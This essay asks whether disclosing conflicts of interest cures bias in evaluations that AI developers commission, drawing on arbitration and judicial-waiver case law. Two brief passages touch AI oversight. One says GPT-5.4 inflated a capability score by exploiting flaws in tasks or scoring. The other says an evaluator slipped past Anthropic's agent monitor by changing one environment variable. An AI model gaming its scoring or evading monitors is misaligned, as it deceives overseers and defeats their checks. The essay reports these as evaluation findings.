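# Whether disclosing conflicts of interest cures bias in evaluations that AI developers commission

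## Commissioned evaluations and the conflicts they carry

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, often ask outside organisations to examine a model before its release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all do this. The evaluators give the model questions or tasks and analyse its responses. Some tests measure the model's abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Evaluators may also examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model. Depending on the results, a developer may add safeguards, test again or postpone the release. The public usually sees a summary of the findings in the "system card" that the developer publishes with a new model, though some evaluators post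 their full reports on their own sites.

Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* separates generating new facts, as testing does, from analysing evidence that already exists. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, runs capability tests and has also reviewed Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk. Bias can enter a test when the tester decides which tasks to set and how hard to push the model. It can enter a review through the developer's choice of what to share, because the reviewer depends heavily on that material.

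Developers also test their own models, with better access than any outsider has. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration acknowledged this advantage but warned that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and held that public trust depends on independence. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives three reasons for engaging outsiders: to build confidence in safety claims, to add methodological independence and to supplement expertise. An evaluator that everyone saw as the developer's mouthpiece could still supply expertise, but it could hardly build confidence or add independence.

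### Who chooses, and who relies

Developers usually choose their evaluators because they control the access evaluators need. Outsiders need the company's permission to test an unreleased model or read its logs. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), this control of information gives developers power over what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public. The companies' safety policies preserve that freedom. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind promising external evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI promising it "when available and feasible".

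Lawmakers have begun to limit developers' choice of whether to have an outside assessment, but have done much less to limit their choice of assessor. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year from 2028, but the developer does the hiring. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency designate qualified verification organisations, though as Kalkar and colleagues point out, it does not require any developer to use one. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under schemes like these, the developer would typically still select and pay the body that certifies it.

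A commissioned evaluation is an assessment, paid or unpaid, by an outside body that the developer selected. The list of past work in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows why payment is the wrong test. METR labels its evaluations of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 "Partnership" and those of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 "No company involvement", but it accepted no compensation for any of them. The partnerships still count as commissioned because they depended on a developer's willingness to work with METR in particular.

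A commissioned evaluation involves three roles: the developer commissions it, the evaluator carries it out, and the relying party acts on it without having commissioned it. Relying parties may be customers, regulators, journalists or members of the public. They have no say in who does the evaluation or on what terms, and they can seldom repeat it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

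In a hypothetical case, a developer commissions an evaluator to test how easily attackers can trick a new model into revealing confidential data. The evaluator earned a third of its income last year from this developer and says so on the first page of its report. The result is favourable, with only 2 of 100 attacks succeeding. A hospital reads the report while deciding whether to let the model handle patient records.

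### How a tie can reach the findings

Bias can enter through the developer's choice of evaluator, before the evaluator does any work. Suppose five evaluators are equally honest but differ in how hard they test a model. A developer that has read their past reports can pick the gentlest, and a hospital using the evaluation will get a milder report than the average evaluator would have written, even though the chosen evaluator reported honestly.

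Fees are the most familiar source of conflict. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and refuses any funding that depends on the results. That rule prevents a company from buying a good result, but it cannot stop an assessor from thinking about next year's contract, which matters more to an organisation with few other sources of income. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* makes this point about the field as a whole, where many assessors are small and so risk depending financially on the companies they assess. Other business with the developer can matter as much as the evaluation fee. NPR found that the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff are to assess Anthropic from the inside, already has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

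An evaluator can refuse fees and still receive something of value. METR takes no funding from AI companies and turns away donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses the companies' models for free, through what it describes as "significant free tokens". In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that this free use and its work on nonpublic models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

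The hope of continued access is the source of bias with the best first-hand evidence, because METR has described how it affected its own work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of the exercise as well as smaller judgement calls. It allowed any company to withdraw silently, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak, marginal claim is often reasonable. But readers cannot check whether METR would have left out an equally weak and marginal flattering claim, and METR probably could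 not be certain either.

The strength of this channel depends on how much the evaluator has to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Buck says that losing official relationships with developers would be a setback for his own organisation, Redwood Research, but would not threaten its existence. Both can be right. The evaluator in the invented case would lose a third of its income, so its position is closer to the one Kokotajlo describes than to Redwood's.

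An evaluator's individual employees can also have ties to the developer. One who used to work there may still hold its shares and so gain from a smooth release. Another may hope to work there next. Charnock and colleagues mention contractual cooling-off periods for evaluators, though they propose them to protect the developer's intellectual property, not to prevent lenient assessments. Friendship can also bias an employee who has no financial stake but is reluctant to embarrass someone at the developer.

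Shared views are harder to see than financial ties. People who worry about the same catastrophes tend to agree on what is worth testing and can overlook the same things. Kalkar and colleagues warn of ideological capture as well as industry capture, and argue that evaluation on frontier companies' terms entrenches a narrow, developer-centred idea of what evaluation is for. They have their own position in this dispute, since they favour much more attention to everyday harms in particular settings. But they identify a kind of bias that a list of payments would not reveal.

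Evaluations involve many judgment calls that these motives could influence. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated a "time horizon" of roughly 13 hours, meaning that the model could complete tasks that take a person about that long. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring. Once METR discounted those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Nothing suggests that METR judged wrongly, but the episode shows how much a headline number can depend on what an evaluator decides to count, even when the evaluator is honest.

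The developer can also limit an evaluation by restricting time, access and computing budget. Before the release of OpenAI's Astra model, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on an evaluation period of five business days. SecureBio cut back its plans to fit, but got only four. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, advises that at least 20 are often necessary. NPR learned of the shortfall from SecureBio's own AEF-1 disclosure. Time and budget matter because measured capability rises with effort. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI cites, a tenfold larger token budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget tested. An evaluator who has to stop early will therefore tend to report a less capable, safer-looking model, even if every number in the report is correct. *Open Problems in Frontier AI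 Risk Management* (2026) adds that the conditions of such work can favour quick, scalable, quantitative methods over slower study of how people and institutions use a system.

A developer's influence over method does not always work in its favour. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This should raise the measured capability, which in a test for dangerous capabilities is a worse result for OpenAI.

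Developers can also influence the last stage, editing. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that it had changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone in response to OpenAI's review. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. A veto that is never used can still shape a draft if the author writes with it in mind. SecureBio allows developers to mark confidential business information for redaction but not to hide unfavourable results. METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot allowed developers to withdraw silently. If those with most to hide are more likely to drop out, the published reports as a whole will make the industry look better than it is.

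Many of the conflicts in commissioned evaluations have little to do with the evaluator's character. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of arrangements rather than of evaluators alone. It covers who defines the tasks, who controls computing power and funding, the terms of access, and whether participants can publish, replicate and continue the work.

A conflict of interest can also bias an evaluator against the developer. The evaluator might own shares in a competitor, have donors who want AI development to slow down, have a reputation built on finding dangers, or want to prove its independence by being harsh to a company that pays it. A scoring rule can have the same effect without any conflict. Buck discusses whether assessors should give bad marks to developers that withhold information. This rewards openness, but the marks overstate the risk at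 a company that is merely secretive. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, initially scored Google poorly on security for this reason, and some Google DeepMind staff found its ratings less credible as a result. So a reader who learns only that a conflict exists does not always know which way to correct for it.

### Conflict, appearance and actual bias

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could sway an evaluator's judgement. Bias is an actual tilt in the questions, methods, findings or wording. The appearance of bias is what a reasonable outsider would suspect from the known facts. Official documents tend to group them together. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, credits independent evaluation with eliminating "real or perceived conflicts or biases", a phrase that covers four different things. The Association for Information Systems (AIS, 2026),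 in its guidance for journals, quotes a code of ethics under which members should likewise be forthright about "real or perceived" conflicts.

A conflict of interest, a biased report and the appearance of a conflict can each occur without the others. The evaluator in the invented case has a conflict whatever it wrote, but it may have written the same report as an evaluator with no ties to the developer. An evaluator without ties can still produce a biased report out of habit or by choosing tasks badly. A secret shareholding is a conflict that outsiders can't see, while a false rumour of payment makes an evaluator appear to have a conflict when it doesn't.

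The hospital cannot easily tell these situations apart. To see the bias directly, it would need to compare the report with one that an evaluator without a conflict had written about the same model, with the same access and time, and that second report normally does not exist. Evidence of a conflict is much easier to find because contracts and shareholdings leave records, so rules reasonably concentrate on conflicts. But a documented conflict justifies only a suspicion of bias, and it does not show how large the bias might be. Even a precise financial disclosure, such as "a third of last year's income", does not show how many attacks the evaluator left out.

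### Three things "cure" can mean

When people claim that disclosure cures a conflict, they may have any of three results in mind.

In one sense, a conflict is cured when a party can no longer object to it. A party who knew of the tie and went ahead without protest may lose the right to complain about it afterwards, which lawyers call waiver. In the invented case, the developer knew about the income because it had paid it, so it would be in a weak position to attack the evaluator as compromised if the findings had been unfavorable. Waiver depends on who knew what, when they knew it, and whether they accepted it, so it would be the same whether the result of 2 successful attacks out of 100 was sound or badly skewed. It is also not obvious that the hospital, which accepted nothing, has lost any right of its own.

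Disclosure might also remove the bias itself, by causing the evaluator to write a different report. An evaluator that has to disclose its tie might run harder attacks because it expects suspicious readers, or decline the contract rather than publish what it was paid. Evidence for this effect would have to come from comparing what evaluators do when they must disclose with what they do when they need not. Disclosure could instead make conduct worse, if an evaluator felt it owed readers less care after warning them.

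The remaining possibility is that the tilt stays in the report and the reader corrects for it. The hospital sees the reported result but wants the one that an evaluator without ties to the developer would have reported under the same conditions. To work that out, it needs a fair estimate of the tilt's size and direction, and disclosure of the income only gives it a reason to think there may be a tilt. If the hospital's estimate is too low, it stays misled, and if the estimate is too high, it discards good evidence. Some tilts can't be corrected this way at all, because an attack that the evaluator never tried leaves no number to adjust. AIS remarks on a related difficulty in scholarly publishing, where journals may be unsure how to disclose conflicts because they are uncertain how readers interpret such statements.

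In ISED's guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government asks evaluators to flag any potential conflicts of interest when they report results. An evaluator can do this fully, as the one in the invented case did, without making clear which of the three cures, if any, the hospital has received.

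## The legal rule that informed acceptance ends the objection

Courts have a well-established rule that a party who knows about a decision-maker's conflict of interest and doesn't object usually waives the right to object later.

Many of the cases come from arbitration, in which the two sides of a dispute agree to let private individuals decide it and often pick those individuals themselves. Courts enforce the arbitrators' decision, called the award, and seldom consider whether it was right. The US Federal Arbitration Act lets courts vacate (cancel) an award on only a few grounds, one of which is "evident partiality" in an arbitrator. A party that has lost a large case and has no ordinary appeal therefore has good reason to start looking into the arbitrators' past.

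### Why courts hold parties to their silence

The rule respects the parties' own choice. They agreed to arbitrate, and they may reasonably prefer an arbitrator with a known tie and a good reputation to a stranger. In *Tenaska Energy, Inc. v. Ponderosa Pine Energy, LLC*, a Texas Supreme Court decision, Justice Guzman (2014) quotes Justice White of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1968 that the parties "are the architects of their own arbitration process" and know the standards and reputations of their trade far better than judges do. White wanted arbitrators to disclose their dealings at the outset, while the parties could still turn them down.

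The rule also stops a party from saving an objection until it has lost. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning any hearing, and one side knows that an arbitrator has a tie to its opponent. If it says nothing and wins, it keeps the award. If it loses, it reveals the tie, gets the award cancelled and tries again. Its overall chance of winning rises to 75%, which is one half plus half of one half. The opponent's chance falls to 25%, although it has done nothing wrong. The opponent also has to pay for a second hearing, even if it wins both.

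Parties also want arbitrators who know the field, and people who know a field have usually worked with others in it. *Arbitrator Bias and Evident Partiality* (Borrasso 2024) describes a dispute over new locks for the Panama Canal in which the arbitrators awarded the canal authority about $238 million. The losing contractor, Grupo Unidos, then asked for updated disclosures and challenged all three arbitrators, including the one it had nominated. The disclosures showed that some of the arbitrators and lawyers had worked together in other arbitrations. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit refused to vacate the award. It cited an expert witness's estimate that only several dozen people in the world would be attractive candidates for such a case, and said it was no surprise that they had worked together. If every professional acquaintance disqualified an arbitrator, the parties would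 have to give their most complicated disputes to less knowledgeable arbitrators.

A waiver rule lets the parties decide how much independence to give up in exchange for expertise. That works only if they know about the conflicts, so the courts that enforce waiver most strictly also tend to insist on disclosure.

### What it takes to lose the right

A party loses the right to object to a conflict of interest if it knows the facts that create the conflict, has a real chance to object, and does not do so in time.

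The standard English authority is the Court of Appeal's *Locabail (UK) Ltd v Bayfield Properties Ltd* (decided 1999, reported 2000). The court decided five applications together, all from losing parties who accused judges of bias. It held that a waiver counts only if the party gave it clearly and with full knowledge of the facts relevant to that choice. In the Locabail application itself, the deputy judge was a solicitor who had apparently checked his firm's records for conflicts with the parties but not with the appellant's husband, and he missed a connection. According to Maitland Chambers' summary, the court held that the appellant could not wait to see how her case turned out before pursuing her complaint, and had waived her right to object.

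The most instructive recent case on the American rule is *Biscayne Beach Club Condominium Association, Inc. v. Westchester Surplus Lines Insurance Company*, which the Eleventh Circuit decided in August 2024. After storms damaged a Miami condominium, the owners' association, Biscayne Beach, disagreed with its insurer, Westchester, about the size of the loss. The policy sent such disagreements to appraisal, a process close to arbitration. Each side chose a "competent and impartial" appraiser, the two appraisers chose an umpire, and any two of the three could set the amount. The appraisers therefore had a duty to be impartial even though each side picked and paid its own.

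Biscayne Beach first chose a man who was to receive 10% of whatever it recovered. Westchester objected to this contingency fee, and in October 2018 Biscayne Beach replaced him with Blake Pyka, who agreed orally to work for $325 an hour. In August 2019 Pyka sent an unsigned contract for a 1% contingency fee. He later testified that he had forgotten how he was being paid. Biscayne Beach's lawyer called to remind him, and he never signed the contract.

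Yet on the morning of 3 February 2020, as the panel met for its final negotiations, Pyka wrote to the other members that he had "a very small percentage" in the case. Westchester's appraiser replied at once to confirm that this meant a percentage of the outcome, and the umpire asked why the panel was discussing it then. Pyka answered that he wanted to be clear and that it would not influence him. Westchester did not object. On 12 March the panel valued the loss at about $14 million, 1% of which would have been $140,000. Westchester went to court on 10 April and, after gathering evidence, asked the court to vacate the award, arguing that Pyka had been partial.

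The Eleventh Circuit held that Westchester had waived the objection, reasoning that parties who learn of a potential bias must "object or hold their peace". Westchester had known about the supposed fee for more than two months, and it had shown that it knew how to object by objecting to the first appraiser.

Pyka mistakenly disclosed a fee that did not exist. He was on an hourly rate throughout, so Westchester lost the right to object to a conflict that Pyka did not have. His error did not affect the waiver, because the court looked at what Westchester had heard and what it did next. The court expressly declined to decide Westchester's other arguments, including whether Pyka had been partial.

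Westchester's best argument was that the disclosure came too late to be useful. Pyka had been in the job for 15 months, and an objection on the last day would have wrecked the process. In an earlier decision, University Commons-Urbana, the Eleventh Circuit had suggested that a disclosure might come so late that a party could not afford to object. The Biscayne Beach court replied that such a party would be unlikely to go to court later and ask to start again, since this costs even more. That reply defeats Westchester's argument, because Westchester was asking for exactly such a restart. It is less convincing for a party that runs out of money at the end of the process and finds funds for a challenge only after losing. The court acknowledged that one side's gamesmanship should not force the other to choose between a last-minute delay and a possibly biased panel, but it found that Westchester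 had been able to object and had preferred to wait.

English courts pay more attention to whether the party could choose freely. In *Smith v Kvaerner Cementation Foundations Ltd*, reproduced by vLex, Mr Smith learned on the morning of his hearing that the part-time judge was head of the chambers to which both barristers in the case belonged. His own solicitors told him this and added, by his account, that the judge liked both men and so would be impartial. He went ahead and lost. The Court of Appeal accepted his argument that consent in those circumstances was no waiver. By contrast, the claimant in *Bhardwaj v FDA & Ors* (2016), reported by Employment Cases Update, had agreed to continue before an employment tribunal after one of the people she was suing became a lay member of the tribunal system. The court found that she had made a "free and unpressured decision", so her waiver was valid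 and she could not take it back.

The time a party has to object varies. According to *Birmingham City Council and Another v Yardley* (Kennedy, Jacob and Gage, 2004), a litigant who hears before the case that the judge shares chambers with opposing counsel must complain immediately. The judgment in that case stood even though the judge had delivered it only in draft. Maitland Chambers' *JSC BTA Bank v Mukhtar Ablyazov & Ors* (2012) reports that delay in asking a judge to step down can itself amount to a waiver. The Revised Uniform Arbitration Act, a model law for American states, ties the deadline to the disclosure. According to the official comment in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Revised Uniform Arbitration Act*, a party who receives a disclosure before the hearing must normally object before the hearing. If the arbitrator left out a required disclosure, the party has a reasonable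 period from when it learned, or should have learned, of the fact. The Act applies these duties to both neutral and party-appointed arbitrators, but a party-appointed arbitrator's duty depends on what a reasonable person in a party's position would want to know. The comment specifically mentions the contingency fee as something the neutral arbitrator needs to hear about.

### Ties the party did not know about

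A party cannot accept a conflict that nobody has told it about. The leading American case on undisclosed ties is Commonwealth Coatings v Continental Casualty, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1968. A subcontractor was in dispute with the insurer that had guaranteed a main contractor's obligations. The third arbitrator, whom everyone treated as neutral, was an engineering consultant. As Guzman recounts the facts, the consultant had earned about $12,000 from the main contractor over four or five years, though nothing in the year before the arbitration. The Court found no evidence of actual bias but vacated the award because he had not disclosed the relationship to the subcontractor.

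The justices disagreed on how much an arbitrator must disclose, as the Maine Legislature's text of the uniform act explains. Justice Black, writing for four of them, wanted disclosure of any dealings that might create an impression of possible bias. Justice White and Justice Marshall supplied the deciding votes but would have required disclosure only where an arbitrator had a substantial interest in a firm that did more than trivial business with a party. The three dissenters would have treated some failures to disclose as creating a rebuttable presumption of partiality. Lower courts have disagreed ever since. Some apply Black's test or something close to it, but a larger number, worried about losing expert arbitrators, require more than an impression of possible bias. One federal appeals court required circumstances "powerfully suggestive of bias".

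Whichever test they use, courts allow ties that are too small to matter. Borrasso describes a case in which Argentina challenged an arbitrator who had joined the board of the bank UBS three years into the proceedings. UBS held about $2 billion of investments in two of the companies suing Argentina, less than a tenth of one percent of its $3.6 trillion portfolio. The arbitrator had not known of the investments and resigned from the board when she found out. The court held that she had no duty to disclose such a small interest.

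*Tenaska* is a harder case because the arbitrator disclosed the relationship but left out what made it important. Tenaska had sold a power plant to Ponderosa, which later demanded more than $200 million. Ponderosa's lawyers, two partners at the 700-lawyer firm Nixon Peabody, helped choose Samuel Stern as an arbitrator. Stern disclosed that the firm had named him as an arbitrator in three other cases. He also disclosed a meeting at its offices on behalf of LexSite, an Indian company that hoped to take on some of the firm's litigation work. He said that the firm and LexSite had done no business and that it was "not clear" they ever would. Tenaska instead asked him whether he had ties to the sixteen banks that owned Ponderosa, and went ahead. Each side then proposed a figure, and the panel had to choose one of the two. It voted two to one, with Stern in the majority, for Ponderosa's $125 million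 over Tenaska's $1.25 million.

Tenaska then learned that Stern owned LexSite shares and charged the company $5,000 a month for his services, plus $1,000 for the use of his office. It also learned that all his contacts at the firm were with the two lawyers who represented Ponderosa. In a message to one of them accepting another appointment as arbitrator, he had also asked whether there was any movement on LexSite. The other lawyer had edited his disclosure and written the reassuring sentence about there being no business between them.

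The Texas Supreme Court restored the trial court's order vacating the award. It rejected Ponderosa's argument that an arbitrator need only name each relationship, because this would encourage partial disclosures. It also rejected the waiver argument. The parties had signed an order stating that they had "knowingly waived" all conflicts, but the same clause stated that everyone had fully disclosed them, and Stern had not. Guzman left open whether parties could agree to do without full disclosure.

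An arbitrator's vague disclosure of his interest also decided *Monster Energy Company v. City Beverages, LLC*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit case between the drinks company and one of its distributors. The arbitrator worked through JAMS, a private company that organises arbitrations. As the law firm Pillsbury explains in its comment on the decision, he disclosed during selection that he had an "economic interest" in JAMS's financial success, but not that he owned part of the company. An ordinary arbitrator also does better when the company that sends him work does well, so the phrase gave City Beverages little reason to suspect that he was an owner. An owner shares in the profits from the company's repeat customers, including profits from cases he does not hear. The court vacated the award. Under its test, which Borrasso quotes, the arbitrator's undisclosed interest in a company must be substantial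 and that company's business with a party must be more than trivial.

Two years later, in *EHM Productions, Inc. v. Starline Tours of Hollywood, Inc.* (2021), the same court, the Ninth Circuit, refused to go further. A tour company that had lost to the celebrity news business TMZ complained that the arbitrators had not disclosed JAMS's earlier dealings with TMZ or its lawyers. The court found no evident partiality, and Judge VanDyke declined what he described as an invitation to expand the disclosure rule significantly.

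### How much a party must find out for itself

Courts disagree about what follows when a party could have found out about a tie but did not try. For example, Tenaska could have asked Stern whether he owned LexSite shares, and City Beverages could have asked who owned JAMS.

Some courts treat a hint of a conflict as enough notice. In the Fifth Circuit's *Dealer Computer Services, Inc. v. Michael Motor Company, Inc.* (2012), a computer supplier appointed Carol Butner to an arbitration panel hearing its dispute with a car dealership. She disclosed that she had sat on an earlier panel in a dispute between the supplier and "another party", and said she saw no conflict. She did not name the earlier case, which had involved similar contract language and the same damages expert. One question on her form was whether she had ever served in a case where any of the current witnesses testified. She put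 a question mark between the "yes" and "no" boxes. The dealership raised no concern until the panel had unanimously ruled against it. The trial court vacated the award, but the appeals court reinstated it, holding that parties have a duty to investigate reasonably and that Butner had said enough to put the dealership on notice.

The decision is unpublished, so it has little force as precedent, but other courts have reasoned the same way. The Fifth Circuit cited a court that refused to vacate awards where the losing side could have learned of the tie "just as easily" before the hearing as after it. In another case, the complaining parties had doubts about an arbitrator but chose not to spend money investigating until they lost.

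Guzman took the opposite view. Much like the Fifth Circuit, the intermediate court in Texas had reasoned that Stern's disclosures were enough to require Tenaska to object or ask for more. The Texas Supreme Court reversed because Tenaska was challenging Stern over facts it had not known. Quoting an earlier federal case, the court wrote that holding otherwise "would put a premium on concealment". According to Pillsbury, the Ninth Circuit in Monster Energy also took a narrow view of constructive knowledge, the doctrine that treats people as knowing what they ought to have found out.

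International practice has moved the other way. The International Bar Association, a worldwide lawyers' organisation, issued a new edition of its guidelines on arbitrators' conflicts of interest in February 2024. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Given the green light the IBA modernises guidelines on conflicts of interest* explains that a party waives a potential conflict if it does not expressly object within 30 days of the arbitrator's disclosure or of otherwise learning the facts. The new edition also treats parties as having learned whatever a reasonable enquiry at the outset or during the proceedings would have revealed.

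There are sensible arguments for and against expecting a party to ask questions. Asking takes little effort, and a party that may ignore every hint regains most of the advantage that the waiver rule was meant to take away. But the arbitrator already knows what he owns and who pays him, while the party has to guess what to ask. The two cases also differ in what the missing facts would have changed. Butner had told the parties about cases of this kind and left out the name of one, whereas Stern left out that he stood to gain from pleasing the lawyers in front of him. The sentence that one of those lawyers wrote for him also made further questions look pointless. It is fair to expect a party to follow up an incomplete disclosure, but much less fair when the disclosure is worded in a way that discourages questions.

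### Conflicts that consent cannot cure

Some conflicts disqualify a decision-maker even after full disclosure and express consent. The clearest example is section 455 of title 28 of the US Code, which governs when federal judges must step aside. Subsection (a) covers any case in which someone might reasonably question the judge's impartiality, and subsection (b) lists particular ties. Under subsection (e), which Congress enacted in 1974, a judge may not accept the parties' waiver of any ground listed in subsection (b). The judge may accept a waiver of a ground that arises solely under subsection (a), but only after full disclosure on the record.

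The list includes a financial interest in a party or in the subject of the dispute. The Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Harvey Nobel* (1983) quotes the statute's definition of that interest as ownership "however small". A judge who owns a single share in a company therefore cannot hear its case, even if both sides know about the share and want to continue. The definition leaves out investments such as mutual funds unless the judge helps to manage the fund. Another listed ground is that the judge, while in government service, acted as counsel, adviser or material witness in the case or gave an opinion on its merits. Assistant Attorney General Rakestraw mentioned this ground in the Justice Department's letter on the bill, and noted that judges would have to keep informed about their own finances and those of their spouses and minor children.

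Even on these grounds, which the parties cannot waive, an objection may fail if it comes too late. In the Ninth Circuit's *Reilly v. Hussey* (1993), a couple objected to the financial interest of a judge's spouse about five years and numerous proceedings after the conflict arose. The court acknowledged that no judge may accept a waiver of such a conflict, but said that a party must still raise it in a timely motion.

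In English law, by contrast, a judge with a financial interest in the outcome is disqualified automatically, without any inquiry into the likely effect. The rule goes back to an 1852 case in which the House of Lords set aside orders of the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he held substantial shares in the winning company. Lord Campbell, as the Court of Appeal quotes him, said that no one could suppose the interest had influenced Cottenham in the remotest degree, but that nobody should be a judge in his own cause and the public needed to see that the rule bound even the Lord Chancellor. Modern English courts make an exception for interests too small to affect the decision. Maitland Chambers notes that a party may waive even automatic disqualification, whereas an American federal judge may not accept a waiver when the ground is a financial interest.

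The bar association's guidelines sort conflicts into coloured lists. Aceris Law's *Comparison of 2014 and 2024 IBA Guidelines* (2024) explains that a conflict exists in the situations on the Red List and does not exist in those on the Green List. Situations on the Orange List may raise doubts, depending on the facts, and the arbitrator must disclose them. The International Bar Association's *IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024) divides the Red List into waivable and non-waivable parts. The non-waivable part rests on the same idea as Lord Cottenham's case, that people may not judge their own cause, and it covers, for example, an arbitrator who is a director of one of the parties. Neither 30 days' silence nor an express agreement can waive a conflict of this kind. The guidelines are not law, as Cooley's *International Bar Association Publishes 2024 Guidelines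 on Conflicts of Interest* points out, though parties often write them into their arbitration agreements.

Some conflicts are non-waivable because the public has an interest in whether courts look honest, and litigants cannot give that up on the public's behalf. They can give up only their own protection against a biased judge. The argument against this rule is that it overrides the choices of competent adults, sometimes over a trivial sum. Two companies that both trust a judge who owns one share in one of them still have to start again before another judge, and neither is better off.

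### Why a waiver is not a finding of impartiality

When a court finds a waiver, it decides that a particular party may no longer complain. Kmetyk, Cooper and Williams (2017), in *A party to civil proceedings may waive an objection to a judge*, report an Australian decision on this point. During a personal injury trial in New South Wales, a doctor who had given evidence lodged a complaint that the judge had bullied him. On appeal, the court accepted that a party may waive an objection even to a judge who would otherwise be disqualified for actual bias. Since a waiver can be valid when the judge is biased, it is not evidence that the judge is impartial.

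Locabail treats bias and waiver as separate questions. The Court of Appeal asked whether there was a "real danger" of bias and found none, because the deputy judge had not known of his firm's connection and it could not have influenced him. Its finding that the appellant had waived her objection was a separate reason for refusing her application. In another of the five applications, the court did find a real danger. According to Maitland Chambers, a part-time judge in an injury case had written articles with such strong views against insurers that he might unconsciously have leant towards the claimant, and the court ordered a retrial. It based that decision on the articles and their tone, which is a separate matter from whether anyone knew about them and failed to object.

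Even that inquiry covered only the danger of bias. The Court of Appeal explained that litigants rarely prove actual bias, partly because the law does not let anyone question a judge about what influenced the decision. So a successful challenge does not show that the decision-maker was biased. After vacating a $125 million award, Guzman added that the ruling did not indicate that Stern was actually biased, and that reasonable people could disagree about how his ties were likely to affect him.

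Tenaska got a new arbitration, while Westchester remained bound by a $14 million award. The outcomes differed because of what each losing party had known before the decision and what it did about it. The appeal court did not decide in either case whether the challenged person had favoured anyone, so an AI developer's waiver would give the hospital no evidence that the findings are sound.

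## The case for disclosing conflicts and keeping the evaluator

Some people would keep an evaluator with ties to a developer, provided the evaluator discloses them. They argue that excluding everyone with such ties would leave readers with less accurate information than keeping them would. Few people can assess a frontier model well, and many of them have worked with or for the companies that build such models.

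Embedded assessments give outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that barring everyone with prior connections to a frontier developer from this work would probably be "both impractical and undesirable", because so few people have the relevant expertise. They concluded that disclosing and managing conflicts, in proportion to their seriousness, would be particularly important. The appeals court in the Panama Canal case reasoned similarly about the small pool of expert arbitrators.

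### How far the shortage of experts justifies the ties

Experience matters because many flaws are invisible to someone who doesn't know how these systems work. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues recount that the monitor covered only traffic that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it runs, relabelled the traffic so that it bypassed the monitor. METR said that some of the vulnerabilities would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Judging whether today's alignment techniques will still work on more capable models is even harder, and may take expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's.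 A developer's alignment team is an obvious place to acquire that expertise.

Demand for these people is also growing. Besides Illinois's annual audits, Kalkar and colleagues describe a bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, that would require large developers to have a licensed verification organisation assess them every six months. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Developers want the same skills for their own purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a process in which a company's internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, with outsiders supporting either stage "where appropriate".

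The argument for keeping a conflicted evaluator works when the available replacement would miss more than the conflict hides. In the invented case, the evaluator with the tie got 2 of 100 attacks through. Suppose an equally skilled evaluator with no ties would have got 5 through, and an inexperienced one with no ties only 1. The tie then hid 3 successful attacks from the hospital, but the inexperienced evaluator would have missed 4, so the hospital is slightly better off with the conflicted expert. Both errors make the model look safer than it is, because a failed attack counts in the model's favour whether the attacker held back or lacked skill. A strict independence rule could therefore give a developer a more flattering report than a biased expert would have written.

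If inexperience had hidden only 1 successful attack, the hospital should instead prefer the newcomer. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate how much inexperience or bias hides, so their conclusion is a judgement about which hides more. That judgement is reasonable for the most technical work, such as testing a monitor from the inside, but less obvious for work that many security firms could do. Inexperience and bias may also affect different findings, because an inexperienced evaluator misses whatever is hard to find, while an evaluator that wants another contract has most reason to soften the finding that would hurt the developer most.

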